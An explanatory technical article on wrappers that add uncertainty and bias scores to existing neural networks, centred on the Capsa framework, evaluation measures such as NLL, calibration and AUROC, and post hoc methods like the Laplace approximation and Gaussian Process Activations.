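# Wrappers that add bias, label-noise and uncertainty estimates to existing neural networks

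## What a wrapper adds to a trained network

A wrapper is a procedure that turns an existing neural network (the base network), whether or not it has been trained, into one that returns one or more risk scores along with its usual prediction. A risk score is a number that indicates how far a user can trust that prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes two uses for such scores: a car can rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a hospital can pass a doubtful automated diagnosis to a doctor.

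Estimating distance from a single photograph shows why the extra numbers matter. A small object nearby and a large one far away can look alike, so a network has to rely on patterns in the photographs it was trained on. In *Capsa*, Lolla, Elistratov and colleagues (2023) describe a framework of the same name for building wrappers, from the company Themis AI. They trained a depth network on 27,000 indoor photographs with measured distances and then ran it on pictures of streets. A plain depth network estimates a distance for every pixel of a street, just as it does for a kitchen, and its output doesn't show that the street is unfamiliar.

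Such a network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the results on. To set the weights, a training program feeds in photographs with measured distances, computes a loss (a single number that grows with the gap between predicted and measured distances) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The feature extractor is the chain up to its last layer, and its output, the features, is a list of numbers that summarises the photograph. A head is a small set of layers that takes the features as input and produces one output, in this case a map of distances.

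Lolla and colleagues write a wrapper as a function Φ that takes a network f and returns another network, g = Φ(f). Given a photograph x, the base network returns a depth map. The wrapped network returns a pair, g(x) = (ŷ, R), where ŷ is the depth map and R is the list of risk scores. The change to the network can be very small. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) applies five methods to DepthAnythingV2, a large pretrained depth model. Two of them only add a second output channel to the depth head, for each pixel's uncertainty. In the smallest version of the model, this raised the arithmetic per image from 66.82 to 66.83 billion operations. Capsa automates such changes and lets several risk scores share one feature extractor.

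### Three risks, and three meanings of "bias"

Capsa reports three risks, one of which is representation bias, meaning that some combinations of input features are much rarer in the training data than others. Lolla and colleagues cite driving data, in which straight, sunlit, empty roads outnumber every other combination, while a wet bend at dusk may appear only a handful of times. Unexpectedly, a low bias score can indicate this risk. In MIT Introduction to Deep Learning's course notebook *Introduction to Capsa* (2023), a high score means that many training examples lie near the input.

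Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a featureless wall, which offers almost no cue to distance no matter how many similar photographs are in the training set.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could remove it. For example, a network trained on indoor pictures has epistemic uncertainty about a street picture, which shrinks if its training data includes enough labelled street pictures. Kendall and Gal point out that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs of this kind. This is because a network that learned to estimate noise indoors has to extrapolate when it estimates noise outdoors. Researchers still dispute how cleanly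 any added output can separate noise from missing knowledge.

Representation bias describes the data set and epistemic uncertainty describes the model, so the two overlap but can differ. The network can predict a rare scene well if that scene follows the same simple rule as the common ones, and a common scene may still be hard to learn.

"Bias" here means representation bias, but people also use the word for label imbalance and unfair treatment. Label imbalance concerns only how often each label appears. A face detector's training set with 5,000 faces and 5,000 other pictures has balanced labels, but its representation bias is severe if nearly all the faces are light-skinned and well lit. Unfair treatment concerns effects on people, such as a higher error rate for one group. Kendall and Gal mention an image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Having too few examples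 of a group can cause failures like that one, but so can wrong labels for a group with plenty of examples. A shortage of training data on wet bends at dusk, meanwhile, may harm no group in particular. A representation score measures how densely the training examples surround an input. Finding out whether low scores coincide with worse service for some group requires a separate test.

### What stays of the original network

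Engineers often want a post hoc method, meaning one they can apply after training. A strictly post hoc method leaves the base network's weights frozen, or unchanged. Methods differ in how far they meet that condition, which determines how much computation they need and whether they keep the network's original predictions.

The wrappers that change a network least freeze all its weights and train no new layers. Of these, temperature scaling needs the least computation. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class. Temperature scaling divides these numbers by a constant T before a fixed formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If the raw numbers for two classes are 4 and 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 without scaling, and 0.73 and 0.27 with T = 2. The top class stays the same because dividing by a positive number preserves the order. Choosing T requires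 a set of labelled examples that were not used in training.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) note in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* that temperature scaling supplies no epistemic uncertainty. Their own method does, and it also keeps all weights frozen. It runs the training inputs through the network once, stores the values that arise inside selected layers, and reports a variance that grows as a new input's internal values move away from the stored ones. The method is constructed so that the predictions stay exactly the same. It requires access to the training inputs, memory for the stored values and a search through them at each prediction. Freezing the weights does not always leave the predictions unchanged. The Laplace approximation treats the finished weights as the centre of a range of plausible weights, and Bergna and colleagues classify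 it as a post hoc method that alters the predictions.

A middle option is to freeze the base network and train new heads on its feature extractor. The original head still receives the same features, so its predicted distances don't change. The user needs labelled data and a shorter training run than the first. If the extractor has discarded the details that distinguish a street from a kitchen, the new head can't recover them. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, avoid using the features at all, for cases in which the base network's internals are inaccessible. They train a separate variance model that takes the photograph and the frozen network's depth map as input. For indoor depth, they trained it on about 3,000 labelled images, a tenth of the original training data. Fitting their added models took from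 a few minutes to about two hours on one graphics processor. The added depth model has the same architecture as the base network, so every prediction needs roughly twice the computation.

Some wrappers modify the network, and the user then retrains all of it. Capsa works this way, and the MIT notebook retrains its small example network after each wrapping. This requires the full training data and enough compute for a full training run, and it produces a different network. In the depth experiment of Lolla and colleagues, the base network had a test loss of 0.0027. Mean and variance estimation (MVE), which trains a network to output a variance as well as a prediction, had a loss of 0.0036, with a spread of 0.0010. An ensemble, in which the wrapper averages the predictions of several separately trained copies, had a loss of 0.0023. Because of the spread in the MVE result, this experiment alone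 does not establish that the variance output raised the loss.

Bramlage and Curio give a reason to expect some, however. When a network learns mean and variance together, it fits each against a value of the other that is still wrong, and the errors compound. Landgraf and colleagues found mixed results. On indoor scenes, adding a variance output raised the typical error of their largest model from 0.270 to 0.285 metres and lowered that of the middle-sized one from 0.307 to 0.305. On street scenes, the smallest model got worse (7.14 to 7.74) and the largest got slightly better (6.66 to 6.56). The average error changes little in most of these cases, but there is no guarantee that a retrained network will give the same answer as before for a given photograph.

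The compute needed to run a network varies separately from the compute needed to train it. In the same study, the variance output left the smallest model's time per image at 12.9 milliseconds. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network ten times with randomly chosen parts switched off and takes the variance of the ten results, took 128.4 milliseconds.

### Measures of a risk score

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores a predicted distribution against the measured value y, and lower is better. For a bell-shaped prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is, up to a constant, (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ². If the prediction is 2 metres off, the NLL is 1.19 with σ = 2, 7.31 with an overconfident σ = 0.5, and 3.00 with an overly cautious σ = 20. The same formula can serve as a training loss, which is how MVE learns a variance even though, as Kendall and Gal stress, no training example carries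 an "uncertainty label". The network lowers its loss by raising σ where its errors are large and lowering σ where they are small.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If 70 of 100 predictions at 0.8 are right and 60 of another 100 at 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 0.05. A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that the confidence GPT-3.5 expressed in words looked well calibrated on a quiz data set because the questions were easy and the model gave the same high confidence throughout.

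Coverage is the share of cases in which the true answer falls inside the predicted set or interval. A wrapper might predict a range of distances, such as 3.0 to 3.6 metres, for each of 100 photographs, with a stated coverage of 90%. If 84 of the ranges contain the true distance, the actual coverage is 84%, six percentage points below the stated level. The width of the intervals also matters, because a range from zero to a kilometre would contain nearly every true distance but be too wide to be useful.

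Selective prediction means answering only when the risk score is below a threshold. For example, a network might get 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, with 70 of those errors among the 200 answers with the highest risk scores. Withholding those 200 answers leaves 30 errors in 800, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. Withholding 200 answers at random would leave it near 10%. In selective prediction, "coverage" often means the share of inputs answered, here 80%, which is unrelated to the coverage of intervals.

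AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, such as familiar inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two OOD street pictures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar indoor pictures score 0.5 and 0.1, the street picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand would not change it, even though the scores would no longer be calibrated.

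### Why every test uses a substitute

None of these measures compares a risk score with the true uncertainty of a prediction, because that is almost never available. Uncertainty is a property of the distribution of values that a measurement could have given, and a data set normally records only one value per input. If a wrapper reports 4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the sensor reads 4.3, the reading is consistent with that standard deviation, but also with one of 0.3 or 2.

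Epistemic uncertainty is harder still, since it requires a comparison with the best possible predictor. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) writes the expected loss of a prediction as T = A + E, where A is the loss that even the best possible predictor would incur and E, the regret, is the excess. For example, suppose 50 people label a blurred picture, and 30 choose "cat" and 20 choose "dog". If we take their votes as the true distribution, the best possible answer is "cat", which is wrong 40% of the time. A network that answers "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so A is 0.40 and E is 0.20. If the data set holds only one label for the picture, and it happens to be "dog", the network appears to make no error, and neither A nor E can be computed.

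Researchers therefore test risk scores on tasks that a good score should help with. OOD detection tests whether the score can pick out inputs from another data set, as a substitute for inputs the model has not learned. Selective prediction tests whether it can pick out wrong predictions, as a substitute for uncertain ones. These substitutes are imperfect because a network may predict an unfamiliar street correctly or guess right about a picture too blurred to make out. A survey, *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), found that almost all the works it covered relied on OOD detection, and it adds that calibration does not reveal the quality of the uncertainty estimates themselves. A score can also do well for the wrong reason. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* describes a language model whose uncertainty tracked its errors closely because its training had not converged properly.

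The choice of substitute affects which method ranks first. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about fifty human labels each, to estimate the regret directly. They ranked fourteen methods by how well their scores identified regret, then compared this ranking with those from the usual tasks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement with OOD detection was 0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. The agreement with selective prediction was 0.96, but it dropped to 0.25 on one set of tree photographs, with networks trained on the full spread of human labels. The fifty labels are an imperfect reference because they record how people disagree about a picture and would not reveal a mistake that all of them share.

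## How Capsa rebuilds a network to report three risks

Capsa grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on self-driving cars and face recognition. According to MIT News' *Teaching AI models what they don't know*, Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, received funding from Toyota in 2018 to study the reliability of a driving system that used machine learning. In separate work, Rus, Alexander Amini and their collaborators built an algorithm that detected racial and gender bias in face recognition systems and reweighted the training data to counter it. In 2021 Rus, Amini and Elaheh Ahmadi applied a similar approach to models that predict the properties of candidate drugs, and later that year they founded Themis AI.

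Amini announced Capsa as a free public release in a set of slides from November 2022, *End-to-End Robust and Trustworthy AI Solutions*. The slides first present two earlier methods from the group. One finds rare kinds of faces in a data set by compressing each picture into a short list of numbers. The other, evidential regression, trains a network to output a distribution over its own mean and variance. The first method carries over into Capsa's bias score, but evidential regression is not among the five wrappers listed in the Capsa paper.

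Lolla and colleagues presented that paper at a 2022 workshop on machine learning for autonomous driving and posted it in 2023. They refer readers to a product named Capsa Pro for software with all the functions they describe. In 2023, MIT's deep learning course used a freely installable version written for TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. Capsa has since become a commercial product. The SI Lab's *Themis AI*, an entry in a directory of vendors, describes it as a proprietary platform that supports TensorFlow and PyTorch, another widely used library.

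### The four steps

Lolla and colleagues argue that methods for estimating risk are hard to adopt because each one requires its own engineering changes. To solve this, they break every method into the same four steps, which software can carry out.

The small face detector in *Mitigating Bias and Uncertainty in Facial Detection Systems* (2023), a course notebook from MIT Introduction to Deep Learning, illustrates the steps. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture and returns one number, which is high if the picture contains a face. Five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, each halve its width and height, leaving a 2-by-2 grid. A sixth layer turns the grid into 512 features, and a final layer turns those into the output.

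The first step separates the feature extractor from the head so that several wrappers can share the extractor. In the face detector, the extractor has about 310,000 weights and the head has only 513. Nearly all the computation happens in the extractor, so adding a second head that reads the same 512 features takes very little extra computation.

In the second step, Capsa modifies the existing layers if the method requires it. To build a Bayesian neural network, for example, it replaces every fixed weight with a distribution. A weight of 0.8 might become a bell curve centred on 0.8, and the network draws a new value from the curve each time it runs. Lolla and colleagues say that wrappers preserve the structure and function of the network, but this kind of change alters how the network computes its original prediction.

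The third step adds new parts, which range from a single layer to whole networks. Mean and variance estimation needs only one layer, which takes the features as input and outputs a standard deviation. In the face detector, this layer adds 513 weights. An ensemble needs complete copies of the network.

Finally, Capsa combines the user's original loss with one for the risk score. The original loss does not depend on the output of a newly added layer, so training with that loss alone would leave the layer at its random starting values. Capsa also creates a custom procedure for running and training the network, and the user can start training with the same commands as before.

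The paper's five wrappers use different combinations of these steps. The last column of the table gives each score's unit for a network that predicts distances in metres.

| Wrapper | Change to existing layers | Added parts | Change to loss or training | Risk score | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Random switches after fully connected and convolutional layers | None | None | Variance of T passes | Square metres |
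| Ensemble | None | Copies of the network, N in all | A separate loss and weight-updating routine for each copy | Variance of the N predictions | Square metres |
| Variational autoencoder | None | A decoder | Reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the compressed data orderly | Reconstruction error | Squared pixel brightness |
| Mean and variance estimation | None | A layer for the standard deviation | Negative log-likelihood; for classifiers, the usual loss on randomly perturbed class scores | Predicted variance | Square metres |
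| Histogram bias | None | None | A count of feature values after every batch of examples | Joint probability of the features | None |

### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single one. Engineers normally switch it off after training. The wrapper leaves it on, runs the same input T times, and returns the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their variance as the risk score.

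Suppose five passes over one photograph estimate the distance to a wall as 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 metres. The prediction is the mean, 3.1 metres, and the variance is 0.04 square metres, a standard deviation of 0.2 metres.

This variance can be read as epistemic uncertainty because training penalises errors no matter which values the network has switched off. This pushes all the thinned-out versions of the network towards similar answers on familiar pictures, but not on unfamiliar ones. The versions share most of their weights, however, so they can also agree on a wrong answer.

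The estimated variance depends only partly on the input. It also depends on the dropout rate, which is the share of values that the network switches off, and on the number of passes. At a dropout rate of zero, all passes are identical, so the variance is zero for every picture, however unusual. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from ten passes has a standard error of about 47% of the true variance. With 100 passes this falls to about 14%, but each prediction takes ten times as much computation.

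### Ensembles

An ensemble wrapper makes copies of the whole network without changing its layers. Each copy starts from different random weights and trains with its own loss. The wrapper uses the average of their outputs as the prediction and the variance as the risk score.

Copies that fit the training data about equally well can still disagree on inputs unlike that data. Three copies of a depth network trained on indoor scenes might put a kitchen cupboard at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, with a variance of 0.007, and a street sign at 3, 6 and 12 metres, with a variance of 14. As with dropout, the variance measures only how much the copies differ, so it stays small if they all make the same mistake.

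Sharing a feature extractor helps little here, because the copies of the face detector could then differ only in the 513 weights of their heads, which would leave them fewer ways to disagree. Capsa instead manages the copies' training automatically and runs them in parallel. Training the ensemble is still slow. On Kin8nm, one of the standard data sets in the paper, Lolla and colleagues report a training time of 857 seconds for the ensemble and 311 for dropout.

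### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network, which tries to rebuild the input from that list. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting distributions. The training loss combines the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the input and its rebuilt version, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the distributions move away from a standard bell curve. The divergence term keeps the compressed inputs from scattering into isolated clusters.

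Capsa uses the base network's feature extractor as the encoder. Where it can, it builds the decoder automatically by reversing the extractor's layers. In the face detection notebook, the user has to write the decoder by hand. That decoder has one layer that produces a 2-by-2 grid and five more that each double the width and height, back to 64 by 64 pixels.

The risk score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the input and the decoder's output. If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the decoder returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the error is (0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017. The face detector's autoencoder compresses 12,288 pixel values into 32 numbers. It can reconstruct a picture reasonably well only by using regularities in the training pictures, such as the usual position of the eyes, so a picture without those regularities should have a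 high error. The method doesn't need copies of the network or repeated passes.

But the score measures how hard a picture is to rebuild, which may have little to do with whether the prediction is right. A portrait in front of detailed wallpaper can have a high reconstruction error even if the face is obvious, and a blank grey square is easy to rebuild even if the detector was never trained on one. Lolla and colleagues found that the faces with the highest scores had features such as sunglasses, hats and coloured lighting. They interpret these as features that make prediction harder, but they also make a picture harder to rebuild, so the examples don't show which difficulty the score reflects.

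### Training several wrappers together

Capsa can attach several wrappers to one extractor and train them jointly. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises, and training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient to reduce the loss. Each weight in the shared extractor has one gradient per loss, and Capsa updates the weight in one step using their sum. A weight in an added part, such as the decoder, has gradients only from the losses that depend on it.

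For example, one shared weight might have a gradient of 0.6 for the depth loss and −0.2 for the reconstruction loss. The sum is 0.4, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.04. The reconstruction loss alone would have raised it by 0.02. The extractor is therefore a compromise between the tasks, so adding a risk score can change the depth predictions.

The compromise depends on the scale of each loss. If the reconstruction loss were ten times larger, perhaps because the programmer summed over pixels instead of averaging, its gradient would be −2.0. The total gradient would then be −1.4, and the weight would rise by 0.14 instead of falling. Lolla and colleagues give no rule for balancing the losses.

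Joint training saves time. On Kin8nm, dropout took 311 seconds to train, the autoencoder 440 and the two together 457, about 39% less than the 751 seconds needed to train them separately. Lolla and colleagues describe composed metrics as faster and more accurate than individual ones. The timings support the speed claim only when compared with training both wrappers separately, since the combination took longer than either wrapper alone. In the depth experiment, dropout distinguished street pictures from indoor ones with an AUROC of 0.9986, and adding the autoencoder raised this to 0.9988, a difference much smaller than the spread of either result.

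One autoencoder can also supply two scores. The notebook's face detector uses a combined wrapper that computes the representation score by counting how often each range of values occurs in the 32 compressed numbers. The wrapper also reports the reconstruction error as epistemic uncertainty. The user trains one wrapped network and gets the prediction and both scores from a single command.

### Wrappers in series and in parallel

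Lolla and colleagues distinguish between combining wrappers in parallel and in series. In parallel, each wrapper produces its own score. A variance layer might estimate the noise in the labels while an ensemble measures disagreement between copies of the network. In series, one wrapper goes around another. For instance, an ensemble around mean and variance estimation consists of N networks that each predict both a mean and a variance.

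Suppose three such networks estimate the distance to an object. Their means are 2, 4 and 6 metres, and each predicts a variance of 1 square metre. Lolla and colleagues suggest treating the ensemble as a mixture of normal distributions. To draw a value from this mixture, one picks one of the three bell curves at random and then draws from that curve. If network i predicts mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

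(1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ)².

The first term is the average predicted noise, (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The second is the disagreement between the networks. Their predictions average 4 metres, so the disagreement is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. The total is about 3.67 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 metres.

Splitting the total is useful because noise and disagreement have different remedies. If all three networks predicted a mean of 4 and a variance of 3.67, the total would be the same but all of it would be noise, and a better distance sensor might help. When the networks disagree, collecting more training examples may help instead. Neither part measures an error that the networks share. If the object were really 12 metres away, all three means would be far too low, but the total would still be 3.67.

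Lolla and colleagues also describe a simpler use of wrappers in series, in which Capsa averages a risk score over the copies to make it more stable. Averaging the three variances gives 1 and ignores the disagreement between the copies. An interval of two standard deviations around the prediction then runs from 2 to 6 metres. If the user instead treats the ensemble as a mixture, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.8 metres.

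### What the framework unifies

Capsa gives different methods a common interface. In the introductory notebook from MIT Introduction to Deep Learning, the user applies histogram, variance and ensemble wrappers to the same small network with nearly identical commands. The variance and ensemble wrappers each return an object with labelled entries for the prediction and the risk score. An engineer can therefore swap one method for another without rewriting the training code.

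Other tools offer this convenience too. *Uncertainty Wizard*, which won a best paper award at a 2021 software testing conference, converts existing models written in Keras, an interface to TensorFlow. The developers of *probly*, a newer library, advertise more than 40 methods behind one interface, single-line conversion, and support for models from several software libraries. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which introduces a library for PyTorch, nonetheless says that the field still lacks a unified tool for evaluating and integrating such methods. Developers of a new library have a reason to say this, but it does suggest that Capsa had not become a common standard three years after its workshop paper.

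The wrappers share an interface, but their scores differ in units and meaning. For a depth network, dropout, ensembles and variance layers all return scores in square metres, although a variance layer estimates noise and the other two estimate disagreement between predictions. An autoencoder returns squared differences in pixel brightness. A histogram returns a probability, so a low score means that the input is rare, whereas for the other methods a high score signals risk.

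The scores can also differ enormously in size. The notebook's histogram divides the values of each of the 32 compressed numbers into five ranges. Suppose each of a picture's numbers falls into a range that contains a fifth of the data. If the wrapper multiplies these frequencies to get the joint probability, the result is about 4 × 10⁻²³, even though the picture is ordinary. Such a score is useful for ranking pictures, but adding it to a variance makes no sense.

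Lolla and colleagues do add some scores together. To combine an autoencoder with dropout, they propose "a weighted sum of their variances", but they don't derive the weights. Suppose dropout gives a variance of 0.25 square metres and the autoencoder gives a reconstruction error of 0.02. With equal weights, the sum is 0.27, and 93% of it comes from dropout. If the engineer switches from metres to centimetres, the dropout variance becomes 2,500 and the autoencoder's contribution becomes negligible, even though the photograph and the quality of the predictions haven't changed.

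Lolla and colleagues' alternative is to run the autoencoder several times with dropout on and treat each run as a normal distribution, which needs a variance. The reconstruction error is in squared brightness and the variance is in square metres, so using the error as the variance would require a conversion rule, which they do not give. The same problem arises for the autoencoder on its own, because they report its negative log-likelihood, which also requires a variance for the prediction.

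An engineer could put the scores on a common scale by replacing each one with its rank among held-out examples. A picture might then be at the 90th percentile for dropout and the 60th for reconstruction error. The engineer would still have to decide how much each rank should count, which depends on the purpose, since someone looking for wrong labels needs a different combination from someone looking for unfamiliar streets.

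### "Vacuitic" uncertainty

The 2022 paper's three risk categories included representation bias, but the later commercial library's do not. *Capsa Documentation*, a mirrored copy of the library's manual, lists aleatoric, epistemic and "vacuitic" uncertainty. "Vacuitic" refers to what the model has not seen before, because of missing training data or anomalies.

The manual explains the distinction with a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs. Some dog pictures are so blurry that human labellers mistook them for cats, which leads to high aleatoric uncertainty. A dog from a breed that was rare in the training data leads to epistemic uncertainty, because the classifier can still detect features common to all dogs but receives a weaker signal. A horse leads to vacuitic uncertainty, because the classifier has to label it a cat or a dog. It may do so with high confidence, so a user needs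 a separate score to notice that the picture is neither.

Lolla and colleagues counted all unfamiliar inputs under epistemic uncertainty, together with rare examples and those that are hard to learn. Separating the horse from the rare dog is useful in practice because a few more labelled pictures of the breed would help with the dog, while the system should reject the horse, which belongs to neither class.

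The boundary between epistemic and vacuitic causes is not sharp, however. The manual's epistemic example is a breed with "few, if any" examples in the training data. If there are none, the breed is missing from that data, which is the manual's definition of a vacuitic cause. Whether an unseen breed counts as epistemic or vacuitic depends on how similar it is to the dogs in the training set.

### How much training an existing model needs

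Themis AI markets Capsa as an addition to customers' existing models. MIT News says the platform can work with any machine-learning model. Ai4's *Themis AI*, a profile of the company for a 2024 trade conference, claims that a single line of code makes an existing model better. The line of code exists, but "existing model" can mean either a design (the arrangement of layers) or a finished network with trained weights.

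The notebooks support the claim for network designs. In both, the user wraps an untrained network and then trains it, with 30 passes through the data in the introductory notebook and six in the face detection notebook.

The manual lists requirements for applying four of the wrappers to trained networks. It calls any training before wrapping "pre-training" and any training afterwards "fine-tuning", even if the network is trained from scratch. The memory, speed and quality ratings in the table below come from the manual.

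| Wrapper, by type of uncertainty | Training after wrapping | Training before wrapping | Quality of the estimates | Speed | Memory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Needed | Advised against | High | Fast | Medium |
| Epistemic, slower version | Advised | Optional | Low | Slow | Low |
| Epistemic, faster version | Needed | Optional | High | Medium | Medium |
| Vacuitic | Needed | Needed | Medium | Fast | Medium |

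Three of the four wrappers therefore require training after wrapping. The manual only recommends it for the fourth, the slow epistemic wrapper, so a customer could apply that one to a finished network without further training. It is also the only wrapper whose uncertainty estimates the manual rates as low in quality. Its low memory use and low speed are consistent with a method like dropout, which runs the network many times but stores no copies of it.

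The vacuitic wrapper requires training both before and after wrapping, so it suits a customer with a trained network better than the aleatoric wrapper does. The manual advises against starting from trained weights with the aleatoric wrapper. A customer who follows this advice keeps the network's design but discards its trained weights.

The manual gives no reason, but overfitting is a plausible one. An overfitted network makes only small errors on its training labels, so a variance layer trained on those errors would underestimate the noise. If the typical error is 0.1 metres on the training pictures and 0.5 metres on new ones, the layer would learn a variance of 0.01 when the correct value is 0.25.

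By contrast, Bramlage and Curio's argument about compounding errors supports fitting the variance after the mean. An engineer can address both concerns by fitting the variance afterwards on examples that the network did not see in its first training run, but this requires additional labelled data.

Training after wrapping also requires access to the network's weights and suitable training examples. A company that trained its own depth network has both, but one that uses another firm's language model over the internet usually receives only the model's outputs, so it cannot insert layers, add heads or change the loss.

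## Methods that leave the trained weights unchanged

Methods that leave the trained weights unchanged differ mainly in how much of the network and its data they need. The Laplace approximation needs the weights and the training data, while split conformal prediction needs only the network's outputs and some labelled examples.

### The Laplace approximation

Training ends with one value for each weight, but nearby values would often fit the data almost as well. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the weights could move before the fit gets noticeably worse, and uses that range to estimate the uncertainty of the network's predictions. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argue that the method doesn't deserve its reputation for needing a lot of computation and being hard to implement. They provide a software library that applies it to trained PyTorch networks.

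The method starts from the training loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights. If the loss consists of the negative log-likelihood of the labels plus a penalty on large weights, then exp(−L(θ)) is proportional to the probability of θ given the training data. At the trained weights θ*, the loss is at the bottom of a bowl. Its slope there is zero, so its shape nearby depends mainly on its curvature. A loss with the shape of a quadratic bowl corresponds to a Gaussian (a bell curve) over the weights:

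p(θ | data) ≈ N(θ*, H⁻¹)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. For a network with a single weight, H is one number, the curvature of L at θ*. If the weight is 0.8 and the curvature is 100, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the curvature is 4, L is flatter around θ* and the standard deviation is 0.5.

The full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 96 billion entries for the small face detector in the MIT notebook. To reduce that number, engineers can ignore most of the pairs or treat only the last layer as uncertain. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) takes the second approach and holds all earlier layers at their trained values. The face detector's last layer has 513 weights, so its Hessian has only 263,169 entries.

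For a network that predicts one number from the features φ(x), the last-layer version gives a variance of

φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x) + σ².

The first term is the epistemic part, and σ² is the label noise, which the basic version treats as the same for every input. A feature has high curvature if it was often large in the training data. Suppose the curvature is 100 for a feature that is common in kitchens and 4 for one rarely active there, and ignore interactions between them. A kitchen picture with feature values of 2 and 0.1 has an epistemic variance of 4/100 + 0.01/4, or about 0.04 square metres. A street picture with values of 1 and 2 has a variance of 1/100 + 4/4 = 1.01 square metres. However, the method can only detect that the street picture is unfamiliar if the extractor produces unusual features for it.

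The variance also depends on the penalty on large weights. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) writes the penalty's contribution separately, so the variance becomes (H + λI)⁻¹, where H now describes only the fit to the labels. If a feature was zero in every training picture, its curvature is zero and the variance of its weight is 1/λ, so the user has to choose λ with care. Daxberger and colleagues describe choosing it by testing values on held-out labelled examples or, without extra data, by maximising an estimate of how probable the training data are.

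The last-layer version leaves predictions unchanged in regression, but in a classifier it averages the class probabilities over the Gaussian, which makes them less extreme. If a yes-or-no classifier's raw score is 2 with a variance of 4, a standard approximation lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.78. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), even the last-layer version can reduce overconfidence.

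Bergna and colleagues used Laplace methods as baselines. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the last-layer version lowered a classifier's NLL from 0.275 to 0.237. It improved detection of house-number pictures only slightly, from an AUROC of 0.885 to 0.895. Running the test set took 0.96 seconds instead of 0.76, but fitting the method took 4,980 seconds. A faster approximation of the Hessian cut the fitting time to 58 seconds with similar scores.

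### Gaussian Process Activations

Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), a method by Bergna and colleagues, assigns uncertainty to the values a network computes internally instead of to its weights. Each unit in a layer normally passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed activation function, which commonly returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. GAPA replaces this function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a mean and a variance for every input.

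A Gaussian process starts from an assumed mean function and corrects it where the observed values differ from it. GAPA uses the original activation function as the assumed mean and also takes the observed values from that function. The differences are therefore zero, so the mean equals the original activation everywhere and the network's raw output stays exactly the same.

If a new input's list of sums at a layer is at distance d from the list GAPA has stored for one training input, the variance is c²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), apart from a small term for numerical stability. The largest possible variance is c², and ℓ sets how quickly the variance grows with distance. If c² and ℓ are both 1, the variance is 0 at the stored list, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

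Storing and searching every training input would be slow, so GAPA groups the stored lists into clusters and keeps only the cluster centres. For each new input, it finds the 50 nearest centres, computes the variance from them and passes it through the remaining layers. Each unit multiplies each incoming variance by the square of the corresponding weight and adds the results. With weights of 2 and −1 and variances of 0.1 and 0.3, it gets 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

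That sum is correct only if the two incoming errors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the true variance would be about 0.007, and if they always moved in opposite directions, it would be about 1.4. Bergna and colleagues assume independence because tracking the dependence would require a matrix with an entry for every pair of units in a layer.

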